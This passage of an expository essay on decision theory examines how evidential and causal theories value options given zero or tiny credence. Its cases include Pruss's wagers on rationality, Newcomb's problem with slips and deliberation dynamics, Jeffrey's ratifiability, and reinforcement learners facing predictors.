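This shows that agreement is mathematically possible, but it doesn't give an evidential theorist a reason to agree. If the agent had x = 0.9 before becoming certain of A, adopting the causal value of 1/2 would cut B's value from 8 to 0, even though the agent has learned nothing about how the card is related to choosing B.

A more principled approach takes the conditional credences from known chances. One can argue that this is still evidential decision theory, because chances are ordinary evidence. Evidential theorists already use the 1/4 chance of heads when the agent has positive credence in loading the coin, and they can keep using it when that credence is zero without changing the formula or what it measures.

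The opposing argument is that causal judgment now does the work. This is hard to see in the coin example because the agent knows the chance. When it doesn't, it has to average over the possible chances, and there are two ways to do so:

Evidential credence in red = the sum, over c, of c × P(the chance of red is c | B)

Causal credence in red = the sum, over c, of c × P(the chance of red is c)

The sealed card's chance of being red is already 1 or 0. The causal average of that chance is 1/2, while the evidential average is again x. Elstein and Williams say explicitly that the agent should take the expectation using its information about its actual situation, without supposing the act. An evidential theorist who follows them on this is in effect using Lewis's formula.

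Chances also change over time. Elstein and Williams describe Rhodri, a prisoner in a tower. His guards are alert today, so an escape attempt would almost certainly fail. But yesterday evening, the chance of success given an attempt today was high, because the most likely way for him to make one was to drug the guards first. The recommended choice in Newcomb's problem likewise depends on whether one uses the chances from before or after the prediction. Elstein and Williams use the chances at the time of decision, because people decide in light of the effects of their acts. That is a good reason for a causal theorist, but an evidential theorist who accepts it is using a judgment about causes to decide which evidence to ignore.

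Pearl's work suggests another way to keep the conditioning. If we add a variable to the model for whether someone intervenes, conditioning on the intervention has the same effect as do(B), whatever positive prior the intervention has. An evidential theorist could say that the intervention is the agent's real option. However, this assumes that nothing that influences the card also influences whether the agent intervenes, which is false if a mark on the card can influence the agent's decision. Gallow warns that causal decision theory doesn't make this assumption. Under that theory, an agent's choice can be evidence about what someone predicted, but this evidence is not a reason for the choice.

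The evidential theorist can therefore value loading the coin using the known chance of 1/4 without giving up the evidential theory. For the sealed card, the theory stays evidential only if x measures what choosing B would be evidence of, even when the choice has no effect on the card.

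## Options that would be chosen only by mistake

A conditional credence can measure the evidence correctly and still lead an agent to choose the worse option. This happens most easily when the agent would choose an option only by mistake. Choosing such an option would be evidence that something had gone wrong, and evidential decision theory counts how good or bad that news is as part of the option's value. Assigning a value to an option with zero credence doesn't remove this difficulty, which also affects options with small positive credences.

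### A cosmic ray and a blink

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a worse action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it learned it was taking the best action, it would conclude that the rays had damaged it and pay a significant sum for a reset. Suppose the actions are taking a $5 bill and taking a $10 bill, and the agent would pay $7 for the reset. Taking the $10 is then worth $10 − $7 = $3, so the agent takes the $5.

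Someone who learned that the agent had taken the $10 would be right to expect $3. But taking the $10 doesn't cause cosmic ray hits, and an undamaged agent that took it would have $10 and need no reset. Making the rays rarer doesn't raise the value, which is $3 for any positive chance of a hit and therefore also in the limit as that chance goes to zero. The low value is also self-confirming, since an agent that regularly took the $10 would have no reason to treat doing so as a sign of damage.

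A mistake can also make an option look too good. In an example from *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020), someone is rewarded for closing their eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them intentionally. They can't make themselves close their eyes unintentionally, so they sensibly decide to keep them open. If their eyes close anyway, they will probably have closed them unintentionally.

Let the reward be worth 10 and the punishment −10, and suppose the person has credence 0.05 that they will close their eyes unintentionally and 0.001 that they will do so intentionally. Then

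V(closing) = (0.05 × 10 − 0.001 × 10) / 0.051 = 9.6

Keeping their eyes open is worth 0 to the person, so closing them looks much better, but anyone who closes them for that reason is punished. Schwarz points out that causal decision theory can go wrong in the same way, because the reward is also likely supposing the person's eyes close.

Schwarz would remove "closing my eyes" from the list of options. On a condition he calls Maximality, nothing is an option if some other option entails it, and closing one's eyes intentionally entails closing them. The intentional version is worth −10, as it should be. But a person who is certain that they won't do it gives it credence zero, so the ratio formula leaves its value undefined. The ratio formula gives a misleading value for the badly described option and no value for the well-described one. (A Popper function gives the intentional version −10,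 because the punishment follows from the description, provided that the option is a normal condition.)

### Pruss's wagers

Pruss describes two wagers on a fair coin that pay different amounts depending on whether the person who takes them is perfectly rational:

| Wager | Pays on | Perfectly rational | Not perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Heads | $1 (average $0.50) | $3 (average $1.50) |
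| W2 | Tails | $2 (average $1.00) | $1 (average $0.50) |

A perfectly rational agent that knows it is perfectly rational should obviously take W2, which pays it $1 on average, while W1 pays it $0.50. It therefore gives W1 credence zero, and the ratio formula leaves W1's value undefined. Pruss adds that a better definition of conditional credence may only make things worse. Only an imperfectly rational agent would choose W1, and such an agent gets $1.50 from it on average. The intuitive conditional value of W1 is therefore $1.50, which is more than W2 pays any agent on average.

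The wagers pay on opposite sides of the coin so that neither is better on both heads and tails. If one were, a perfectly rational agent might choose it for that reason alone, without comparing expected utilities.

Making the agent less sure of its own rationality doesn't solve the problem, because it replaces an undefined value with a misleading one. Suppose the agent is perfectly rational but only 99% confident of this. If W2 is still the rational choice, then choosing W1 is still a sign of imperfection. As long as W1 has some positive credence, the ratio formula now applies, and it gives W1 a value of exactly $1.50.

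### Two hundred agents

In a comment on his own post, Pruss imagines offering the choice to 200 agents who know that all but two of them are perfectly rational. None of them has any reason to think they are special, so each is 99% confident of being perfectly rational.

Suppose W1 is the rational choice and everyone takes it. On average, 99 of the 198 perfectly rational agents win $1 each and one of the other two agents wins $3, for a total of $102. If everyone had taken W2 instead, 99 agents would have won $2 each and one would have won $1, for a total of $199. Pruss finds it very implausible that the rational choice would cost the group almost half its winnings. He calls the case a kind of reversal of Newcomb's problem, because the agents who follow evidential decision theory end up poorer.

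Now suppose W2 is the rational choice. Then only imperfect agents take W1, and they average $1.50, while those who take W2 average at most $1. Evidential decision theory therefore seems to require W1, which contradicts the supposition. The remaining possibilities are that both choices are rational or that neither is, and Pruss isn't attracted to either.

The evidential theory supports the first hypothesis once everyone believes it. If the perfectly rational agents all take W1, people would choose W2 only by mistake. W2 is then worth $0.50, the average for an imperfect agent, while W1 is worth $0.51. So each agent has a reason to take W1, and nobody finds out that a perfectly rational agent would get $1 on average from W2.

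The theory can also support the hypothesis that both choices are rational. Let y be the probability that an agent is imperfect given that it takes W1. Then

V(W1) = 1.50y + 0.50(1 − y) = 0.50 + y

If W2 is worth $1, the wagers tie when y = 1/2. This happens if the two imperfect agents and exactly two of the 198 perfectly rational ones take W1. But nothing explains why perfectly rational agents should take W1 at a rate of 1 in 99, except that this produces the tie. The two perfectly rational agents who take W1 average $0.50 and would have averaged $1 by taking W2.

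### Where the causal formula breaks down

The causal formula weights hypotheses by the agent's unconditional credences, so one might expect it to ignore what W1 reveals. Pruss uses two hypotheses, that the agent is perfectly rational (R) and that it isn't (not-R). The causal value of W1 is then

U(W1) = 0.99 × (value of W1 and R) + 0.01 × (value of W1 and not-R)

Pruss argues that the first value doesn't exist. If a perfectly rational agent never chooses W1, then "W1 and R" is true in no possible world. He calls conditioning on an empty set "simply nonsense" and distinguishes it from conditioning on a possible event with probability zero, such as a spinner stopping at an exact point. So one can't use the causal formula to recommend W2 either.

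Pruss makes a similar argument about supposition in the comment that proposed the one-cent bonus for essential rationality. If a perfectly rational agent *cannot* act irrationally, then supposing that it loads the coin means supposing something impossible, and Pearl's do-operator sets a variable to a value it can't have.

Whether this is a problem for the causal formula depends on what perfect rationality is. A reader suggests replacing it with a token that the agent has no control over, red for perfectly rational agents and blue for all others. Pruss replies that W1 would still have credence zero if the agent knew it was perfectly rational, and would still be worth $1.50 if the agent were 99% sure. This is a good reply on behalf of the evidential problem, but the token does help the causal formula. If the payout depends on the token, "a holder of a red token takes W1" describes something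 possible, even if no such holder ever does it. Therefore

U(W1) = 0.99 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 1.50 = $0.51

U(W2) = 0.99 × 1.00 + 0.01 × 0.50 = $0.995

These are also the averages for the 200 agents, $102/200 and $199/200. So the causal formula recommends W2 if perfect rationality is a trait that the agent already has and would keep after one bad choice.

If perfect rationality requires making the right choice this time as well, then choosing W1 partly determines whether the agent is perfectly rational. The causal formula therefore shouldn't treat R as a hypothesis about something outside the agent's influence. The wager itself also becomes unclear. If W1 is irrational, anyone who takes it averages $1.50, which seems to make it rational. But if it is rational, a perfectly rational agent that takes it averages only $0.50. Another reader compares a related payment to the liar paradox, which seems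 apt. On this reading, the problem lies as much in the terms of the wager as in the decision theory.

### The repairs applied to the wagers

With rationality understood as a trait the agent already has, the bad verdict comes from a high value of y. W1 beats W2 whenever y is above 1/2, assuming W2 is worth $1. Most of the repairs can give either verdict, depending on what they assume about why someone would take W1:

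| Repair | Assumption about taking W1 | Value of W1 |
|---|---|---|
| Popper function | The agent would give up "I am perfectly rational" | $1.50 |
| Popper function | It would give up "perfectly rational agents never take W1" | $0.50 |
| Trembles | Only a lapse of reason leads to W1 | $1.50 |
| Trembles | The hand of a perfectly rational agent slips | $0.50 |
| Forced exploration | The payer counts exploring as imperfect | $1.50 |
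| Forced exploration | The payer counts exploring as perfectly rational | $0.50 |
| Causal formula | The choice doesn't affect the trait | $0.50 |

The values are for an agent certain that it is perfectly rational, except that exploration gives it a real chance of taking W1.

With a Popper function, the value of W1 depends on which of two certainties the agent would keep if it learned that it had taken W1. If it would keep both under every condition, W1 is abnormal and has no sensible value. With infinitesimal credences, W1 looks better whenever the agent considers "imperfect and W1" more probable than "perfectly rational and W1".

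Selten's trembles come from momentary insanity, which sounds like the kind of imperfection that earns the $3, while a muscle twitch would not earn it. Whether the mistake comes from insanity or a twitch made no difference in the loaded coin case, but it determines which wager to choose.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out another problem with exploration. An exploring agent may take an action because it looks best or because the exploration rule requires it, and others may find one easier to predict than the other. If the payer counts only exploration as imperfect, W1 will average $1.50 in the agent's records while the agent takes it only to explore. Once the agent starts taking W1 deliberately, the payments drop to an average of $0.50. This is the reverse of the troll's bridge, where exploring was fatal and crossing by choice would have been safe.

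If we deny that W1 is a real option, only W2 is left, so the agent takes the right wager without comparing the two. If we instead deny that the agent can be certain of its choice, we get Pruss's 99% version, in which W1 is worth $1.50.

### Evaluating the decision instead of the act

In the first two examples, the act can happen without the agent deciding on it. One reply is therefore to evaluate the decision rather than the act. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that an agent's options are all and only the decisions it can make now.

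There are independent reasons for this view. In Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?*, someone in Damascus is considering a trip to Aleppo. If they decide to go, they will have to hire a horse and pack some clothes, and they may never arrive. Supposing that they *go* to Aleppo guarantees that they arrive and may leave out the preparations. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz says he isn't entirely sure he has arms, because he might be a brain in a vat. Raising his arms would rule this out, which makes it look attractive for a reason unrelated to its effects.

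Evaluating the decision gives the right answer in the eye-closing case, because a blink is not a decision and anyone who decides to close their eyes and does so is punished. In the cosmic-ray case, it helps only if the ray acts after the decision, for example by moving the agent's arm. If the ray would make the agent *decide* on the $10, the decision is as much a sign of damage as the act was. Evaluating the decision does not help with Pruss's wagers, because deciding on W1 is what an imperfectly rational agent would do. It also rules out the harmless explanation that the agent's hand slipped.

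Conditioning on a decision can also hide a danger. Schwarz imagines that there may be a demon who will strike a traveller down if it detects that they are about to decide to turn left. It would strike before the decision was complete, so the traveller can decide to turn left only if there is no demon. Given that decision, the probability of being struck down is zero. The possible demon seems a good reason not to turn left, but neither the evidential nor the causal value of the decision reflects it. Schwarz is inclined to restrict decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions, and worries that he may also have to exclude agents who merely suspect they lack it.

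The agent may also be as certain of its decisions as of its acts. If it is certain that it won't decide on the $10, then that decision has credence zero, and the ratio formula gives 0/0 when we condition on the decision, just as it does for an act with credence zero.

### Jeffrey's ratifiability

Jeffrey's own proposal keeps the decision and the act separate and uses both. He introduced ratifiability in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), with the slogan "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, makes the definition precise. Let D(A) be the decision to do A, and suppose that it has positive probability. Then A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

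the value of A given D(A) ≥ the value of B given D(A)

To value B on the right-hand side, the agent has to consider deciding on A and then doing B. Jeffrey therefore allows for slips between decision and act. For example, a stroke could prevent someone from carrying out a decision to confess to a crime, or a truth drug could make them confess after deciding not to. Without such slips, "D(A) and B" has probability zero. Skyrms avoids this problem by calculating both sides causally, and says that using Jeffrey's values instead would produce nonsense.

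Ratifiability compares the two acts under a single hypothesis about the decision, so whatever the decision reveals about the agent applies to both. This helps with the cosmic ray. Suppose that deciding on the $10 shows that a ray has damaged the agent, and that slips after the decision are harmless twitches:

| | Takes the $5 | Takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Given a decision to take the $5 | $5 | $10 |
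| Given a decision to take the $10 | 5 − 7 = −$2 | 10 − 7 = $3 |

Taking the $10 is better in both rows, so only the $10 is ratifiable, which is the right result. But if only a ray could make the agent take the $10 after deciding on the $5, the top right entry falls to $3, and taking the $5 becomes ratifiable too. The agent's choice can still depend on what a mistake would reveal, which ratifiability was supposed to prevent, because the comparison relies on slips, and slips are mistakes.

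The same thing happens with the wagers. An agent who decides on W2 is perfectly rational and would average $0.50 if their hand slipped and they took W1, so W2 is ratifiable. An agent who decides on W1 is imperfect and would average $1.50 from W1 but only $0.50 from W2, so W1 is ratifiable too. One version of the rule, which Schwarz discusses, breaks such ties by choosing the ratifiable option with the highest value given that one chooses it, which here would be W1.

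Bas van Fraassen raised a similar problem with two prisoners who are very alike. Each gets 4 years if both confess and 1 year if neither does, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets 10 years. Suppose that if something stopped one prisoner from carrying out a decision to confess, it would probably stop the other too. A prisoner who has decided to confess would then expect about 1 year from failing to confess and 4 from confessing, so confessing isn't ratifiable. Jeffrey was nevertheless sure that confessing was the right choice. Sobel doubts that such slips are plausible, since two prisoners are unlikely to have strokes at the same time.

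In his more natural example, someone at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure the vendor has sold out. They also believe that a subliminal advertisement flashes on the screen only when there is popcorn, and that they will go to the lobby only if the advertisement influences them. Suppose going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't, while staying is worth −5 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. If the person has credence 0.01 that there is popcorn, but 0.99 given that they go, then going has an evidential value of 9.8 and a causal value of −9.8.

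Requiring ratifiability doesn't correct this. If the person decides to stay, going anyway would still indicate that the advertisement had worked, so going is still worth about 9.8 and staying isn't ratifiable. If they decide to go, there is almost certainly popcorn, so going is ratifiable. Under this rule, the person should go to the lobby for popcorn that they are 99% sure isn't there.

The examples suggest that ratifiability works only when the slip is unrelated to whatever the agent is uncertain about. It is hard to identify such slips without a judgment about causes, and *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2006) argues that valid arguments from ratifiability presuppose causal decision theory. Jeffrey later wrote in *Decision* that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases".

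It also doesn't remove the problem of credence zero. If the agent is certain that it won't decide on W1, Sobel's definition doesn't apply to W1. W2 is then the only option that can pass the test, so the agent again takes the right wager because the definition leaves out the other one. In a note to *Decision*, Jeffrey accepts that ratios of unconditional probabilities don't determine the values of rejected acts at the moment of decision. He appeals to continuity and uses the values from just before that moment. The resulting limit depends on how the agent approaches the moment of decision.

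### Conditioning on known motives

Ellery Eells defended the evidential theory without changing it. He argued that an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires, and updates on them as it deliberates, will stop treating its act as a sign of anything the act doesn't cause. A background factor can usually influence the act only through the agent's motives. If the agent already knows those motives, the act provides no further evidence of that factor.

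Sobel replies that, even if this is true, the agent can still reach the wrong conclusion. At the cinema, going to the lobby looks better at first, so the person becomes more confident that they will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. They end up nearly certain that there is popcorn whether they go or not. Going is then no longer evidence of popcorn, but only because deliberating has already convinced them that there is some. Eells could respond that someone who knows they are going because of a calculation shouldn't attribute their going to the advertisement. That seems right, but they have to notice this before they start to become more confident that there is popcorn.

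Mistakes are harder for this defence to handle because they often don't arise from the agent's motives. Suppose the agent in the cosmic-ray case knows that it wants money and that it currently values the $10 bill at $3. Nothing in these motives would lead it to take the $10, so if it does, something else must have interfered. Conditioning on its motives therefore makes the act a *stronger* sign of damage. Similarly, if the agent in Pruss's example knows that it prefers W2 but takes W1, its choice is especially good evidence that it is imperfect.

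*Egan and Agents* proposes holding other features fixed too. The agent looks for a feature that matters to the outcome and is correlated with the act but not caused by it, then evaluates the acts on the hypothesis that the feature is present. This gives the right answer in the cosmic-ray case, because damage makes both options worth $7 less, so taking the $10 is better than taking the $5 whether or not the agent is damaged. But "undamaged and takes the $10" may have credence zero, so the agent still needs a Popper function or some other repair. For the wagers, W2 is better if the agent is perfectly rational and W1 is better if it isn't. The agent then has to weight the two hypotheses, and weighting them by its unconditional credences brings back the causal formula.

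### Schwarz's virtual options

Schwarz thinks that evaluating decisions is nearly right, but that any ordinary description of a decision includes either too much or too little information. He proposes adding a "virtual" option proposition to the agent's probability function for each option. For example, suppose a robot's decision module can send a motor command L, which the robot represents by a label L\*. This label is logically independent of every ordinary proposition, so it doesn't entail that the robot moves left or that it decides to. The robot learns from experience what tends to happen when it chooses L\*. It might expect to move left with probability 0.8 and to stay in place with probability 0.2, then change both to 0.5 on learning that the floor is slippery.

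This handles the eye-closing case well. A blink doesn't come from choosing an option, so the rewards for blinking don't affect the value of any virtual option. The option that would make the person close their eyes is one they associate with closing them intentionally, and so with the punishment.

Schwarz's model doesn't settle the other two cases. It makes virtual options *logically* independent of ordinary propositions, but not probabilistically independent, because an agent that expected nothing from its options would have no basis for choosing. The agent can therefore still expect damage given the label for taking the $10, or imperfection given the label for W1. Schwarz says only that his model might explain or even vindicate the intuition that we must treat our choices as interventions. To get the $10 and W2, the agent would have to count what its choice causes and ignore what it reveals,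 which virtual options don't require.

They do make credence zero easier to avoid. Schwarz allows that the extended function might not consist entirely of credences, since a label isn't a way the world might be. Artificial agents often store a "transition model" that gives the probability of each result for each command, and it can include commands the agent is certain not to send. The conditional probabilities are then in effect basic, as in a Popper function.

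But the probability can still be zero if the labels have to be consistent with the agent's ordinary beliefs. Suppose the robot deduces from its own program that its module won't send L, and it has learned that choosing L\* always sends L. Then L\* must have probability zero as well. Either the robot knows too little about how its labels work to conclude this, or it needs conditional probabilities that the ratio formula doesn't define.

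### Accepting the verdict

An evidential decision theorist could also say that the original values were right. If W2 is the rational choice, the people who take W1 average $1.50. Anyone who learned that they had taken W1 should be pleased, and V(W1) is meant to measure only how good that news would be.

Evidence of one's flaws can also be a good reason to act differently. In his replies to readers, Pruss remarks that gambling on whether one is perfectly rational isn't so strange. A perfectly rational person may have no reason to avoid a casino, but anyone else should perhaps stay away. If finding themselves at the door is a sign that they have a gambling problem, they should go home.

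A causal theorist can give the same advice, however, because the gambler's flaw makes the visit itself more harmful. In the cosmic ray case, by contrast, the damage is there whichever bill the agent takes. An agent that finds itself reaching for the $10 may have good reason to pay for a reset, but it should still take the $10, because leaving it behind would only avoid a sign of the damage. An evidential theorist who wants to accept the verdict about the casino but reject the one about the bill needs a relevant difference between the two cases, and the obvious difference is causal.

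Another argument concerns betting. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* claims that a bookmaker can exploit any agent whose expectations about what *would* happen if it took an option differ from its expectations conditional on taking it. The post concludes that the conditional expectations are correct, though it admits that the troll's bridge is a real and worrying problem for evidential agents. If this is right, an agent that expects $1.50 conditional on W1 shouldn't expect only $0.50 when it considers what would happen if it took W1. But bets conditional on W1 are cancelled if the agent takes W2, so an agent that is certain it will take W2 can expect to lose nothing on them, whatever it thinks W1 would pay.

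This leaves the 99% version as the clearest test of whether to accept the verdict, because W1 has positive credence there, so the ratio formula gives it a value. An evidential theorist can insist that $1.50 is correct, but if all 200 agents act on that value, they average $0.51 each and give up an average of $0.995.

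## Newcomb's problem for an agent certain of its choice

Evidential decision theory is best known for its implications in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left it empty if it predicted two-boxing.

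| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever option the agent takes. Then

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000

So the evidential theory recommends taking one box. The causal formula uses the same credence that the million is in the opaque box for both options, so the expected value of two-boxing is always $1,000 higher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer, and causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Ahmed defends the evidential recommendation and accepts that it means choosing options that are evidence of good outcomes but don't cause them.

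These calculations assume that the agent gives both options positive credence. If it is certain which option it will choose, the expected utility of the other is undefined, so the theory needs another way to assign it a value. Some ways of doing so still recommend one-boxing, while others recommend two-boxing.

### How much evidence the rejected option has to provide

Take an agent that is certain it will one-box and certain that the predictor has foreseen this. It expects $1,000,000. Let y be P(million|both boxes), its credence that the million is there given that it takes both boxes. Then

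V(both boxes) = 1,000 + 1,000,000y

One-boxing is at least as good as long as y is no more than 0.999.

Now take an agent that is certain it will two-box and certain that the predictor has foreseen that. It expects $1,000. Let z be P(million|one box). Then

V(one box) = 1,000,000z

Two-boxing is at least as good as long as z is no more than 0.001. (If the predictor is only 99% reliable about the option the agent is certain to take, the thresholds become 0.989 and 0.011.)

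A Popper function can set y and z to anything from 0 to 1. As with Pruss's wagers, the choice depends on which of its certainties the agent would give up if it learned that it had done the other thing:

| Agent certain of | What it would still believe | Credence | V(one box) | V(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | The predictor is right | y = 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| One-boxing | The million is there | y = 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
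| Two-boxing | The predictor is right | z = 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxing | The box is empty | z = 0 | $0 | $1,000 |

Whatever choice an agent was certain of at first, it should one-box if it would keep its trust in the predictor when supposing that it chooses otherwise. It should two-box if it would instead keep its belief about what is in the box.

Game theory contains both rules. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017), players predict each other correctly in all possible worlds, including those where one of them chooses differently. This corresponds to y = 0 and z = 1, and it leads both players to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Fourny contrasts it with the usual assumption behind Nash equilibrium, that the other player's strategy stays fixed while a player considers changing its own (y = 1 and z = 0).

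Values of y and z in between nearly always favour one-boxing, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. With y = z = 1/2, an agent certain it will one-box values taking both boxes at $501,000, so it stays with one. An agent certain it will two-box values taking one box at $500,000, so it should change its mind. Two-boxing is best only if the agent thinks its choice is almost no evidence about the prediction.

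The predictor's track record may be a poor guide to y and z because, as in the card bet, it may come mostly from people who weren't certain what they would do. An agent that surprised itself by taking both boxes might reasonably suspect that it had surprised the predictor too. Relatedly, *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) argues that two-boxing is better if the player doesn't expect the predictor's data to reduce the predictor's uncertainty about the decision by enough, and that one-boxing is better if the player expects the data to make the predictor almost omniscient.

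### A slip after the decision

To make this dependence exact, suppose the agent trembles, meaning that it decides on an option and then, with a small probability e, takes the other by mistake. If the predictor foresees the final act, including any mistake, the opaque box contains the million exactly when the agent takes only that box. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000 for every positive e, and in the limit as e goes to zero.

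But suppose the predictor reads only the decision, and the slip comes afterwards. Let q be the probability that the agent decides on one box. The million is there with probability q, and

P(one box) = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

P(million|one box) = q(1 − e) / [q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e]

P(million|both boxes) = qe / [qe + (1 − q)(1 − e)]

One-boxing is better when the first conditional probability exceeds the second by more than 0.001, because $1,000 is a thousandth of the million. Subtracting and simplifying gives

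difference = q(1 − q)(1 − 2e) / [P(one box) × P(both boxes)]

The difference is zero when q is 0 or 1, since an agent certain of its decision already knows what is in the box. It is largest at q = 1/2, where it equals 1 − 2e. Setting it equal to 0.001 gives

q(1 − q) = 0.001e(1 − e) / [(1 − 2e)(1 − 0.001(1 − 2e))]

For small e the right side is close to 0.001e, so the options tie when q is near 0.001e and again when q is near 1 − 0.001e. The figures for e = 0.01 are:

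| Probability of deciding on one box | P(million), given one box | P(million), given both | V(one box) | V(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0.0000101 | 0.0010001 | 0.0000001 | $1,000.10 | $1,000.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.9999899 | 0.9999999 | 0.9989999 | $999,999.90 | $999,999.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The agent has no reason to change its q in three of these rows. At q = 0, it always decides to take both boxes. It one-boxes only by mistake and then finds the box empty, so two-boxing looks better. At the two ties, neither option looks better. At q = 1, the agent two-boxes only by mistake and then finds the million as well as the thousand. Two-boxing looks $1,000 better, so the agent has a reason to decide on it occasionally.

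The lower tie is unstable. Just above it, one-boxing looks better, so q rises, and just below it, two-boxing looks better, so q falls to 0. The upper tie is stable because the agent moves back towards it from either side. As e goes to zero, the upper tie approaches q = 1 and the lower one approaches q = 0. Certain one-boxing and certain two-boxing are therefore both limits of states that an agent with small slips could settle on.

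Certainty of two-boxing (q = 0) is less stable than certainty of one-boxing (q = 1). With e = 0.01, an agent that starts by deciding on one box more than about once in 99,000 choices will end up near q = 1, and that threshold falls as slips become rarer. Near q = 1, the agent averages almost $1,000,000, while an agent certain of two-boxing averages $990. But an agent that starts at exactly q = 0 never deliberately takes one box, so it can't learn from doing so, and its certainty is self-confirming.

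As e shrinks, the one-boxer's y approaches 0.999, the highest value at which one-boxing is still best. In about one in 1,000 of its two-boxings, the agent takes both boxes deliberately and finds the opaque box empty. The rest are slips, in which it finds the million. Only the rare deliberate choices keep two-boxing from looking better. If the agent decided on one box every time, y would be 1 however small e was.

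### Deliberating until the evidence runs out

Skyrms found the same pattern in a more general model of deliberation, which Huttegger describes. This model replaces slips with the assumption that the gap between P(million|one box) and P(million|both boxes) shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice. The assumption reflects Eells's idea that an agent that knows its own motives learns nothing more from its act. Deliberation then ends in either certain two-boxing or near-certain one-boxing. The near-certain one-boxer is, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". If the conditional credences instead stay fixed during deliberation, the agent almost always ends up one-boxing.

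Huttegger thinks the near-certain one-boxer has stopped deliberating too soon. The two options have the same value for it, but the act and the contents of the box are still correlated, so further reflection could uncover something relevant. In the slip calculation, an agent at the upper tie might notice on reflection that it has decided to take one box. It would then be sure that the million was there, and taking both boxes would be worth $1,000 more than taking one.

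In his own model, the conditional credences keep moving towards each other until they are equal, even while the options are tied. (Where an option has probability zero, he fixes the missing conditional credence by continuity with nearby states.) The agent may lean towards one-boxing at first, but it eventually becomes certain that it will two-box. Evidential and causal decision theory then agree about Newcomb's problem.

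The agreement holds only if the agent can discover, by reflecting, everything its choice would reveal. Huttegger grants that this condition fails if the agent believes the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. He regards such an agent as not fully effective, because something other than its beliefs, desires and decision rule is influencing what it does. That is a reasonable worry about the agent, but it doesn't make the agent's evidence misleading. A predictor with a brain scan or a copy of the source code may well know more than the agent, and an evidential theorist can say that Newcomb's problem was about those cases.

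The reconciliation also doesn't extend easily to other problems. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) applies Huttegger's model to someone who must choose a city to be in tomorrow, knowing that Death has probably predicted the choice and will be waiting there. Whichever city the person leans towards, the other looks safer. Khan shows that the model leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem however the details of the learning process are filled in. In the Damascus problem, the details matter, and agreement with causal theory needs more questionable assumptions.

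Skyrms derives two-boxing more quickly from his result that an agent with enough self-knowledge assigns credence zero to unratifiable options from the start. Only two-boxing is ratifiable here, so the agent is certain that it will two-box and that the opaque box is empty. But his proof assumes that the agent knows it will maximize expected utility in Savage's sense, which in this problem is the causal rule. An agent that knows it follows the evidential rule can't draw the same conclusion, so the result doesn't show that self-knowledge alone leads to two-boxing.

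### Reinforcement learners that face a predictor

One might expect a learner that has experienced both options to settle the matter. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that learn from rewards in environments that respond both to the option the learner takes and to its *policy*, meaning the probabilities with which it takes its options. In one of the paper's examples, drivers who know that a certain type of self-driving car is always careful may cut in front of those cars more often.

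In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is worth 10 when full and the transparent box is worth 5. If p is the probability that the learner takes one box, the opaque box is full with probability p, whatever the learner then does. So

average reward for one box = 10p

average reward for both boxes = 10p + 5

average reward for the policy = 5 + 5p

Under any fixed policy, two-boxing pays 5 more. But the policy itself pays most when p = 1.

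The learners they consider estimate the reward for each option and mostly take the one with the higher estimate. Suppose one of them prefers one-boxing and explores 1% of the time. One-boxing brings it 9.9 on average, and two-boxing brings 14.9. It therefore switches to two-boxing, and the predictor's behaviour changes accordingly. Two-boxing now brings only 5.1, but one-boxing brings 0.1, so the learner has no reason to switch back. Its average reward has fallen by about half, even though its estimates were accurate throughout.

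Bell and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose that the learner's probability of taking the option with the highest estimate approaches 1, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. Then its policy can settle only on a ratifiable one, meaning that every option it takes is among the best available *given that policy*. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is two-boxing. They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, but a learner may never reach it. In their version of the Damascus problem, the only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the option with the higher estimate can't do that, so its policy never settles.

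The result for Newcomb's problem depends on exploration. For the estimates to be accurate for both options, the learner has to keep trying both. If it stops exploring, Bell and colleagues can prove only that the options it still takes have equal value, and every policy of always taking the same option meets that condition, including always one-boxing. In the problem of the bills, exploration freed the agent from its certainty about the $5 bill by correcting a false belief about the rejected option. In Newcomb's problem, exploration costs the one-boxer money, because the learner learns something true that it does not benefit from acting on.

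The one exception is a learner whose trials of two-boxing nearly all fall in rare periods when two-boxing is its policy. Its record for two-boxing would stay near 5, so one-boxing, at nearly 10, would look better. Bell and colleagues describe an exploration mechanism of this kind as "rigged".

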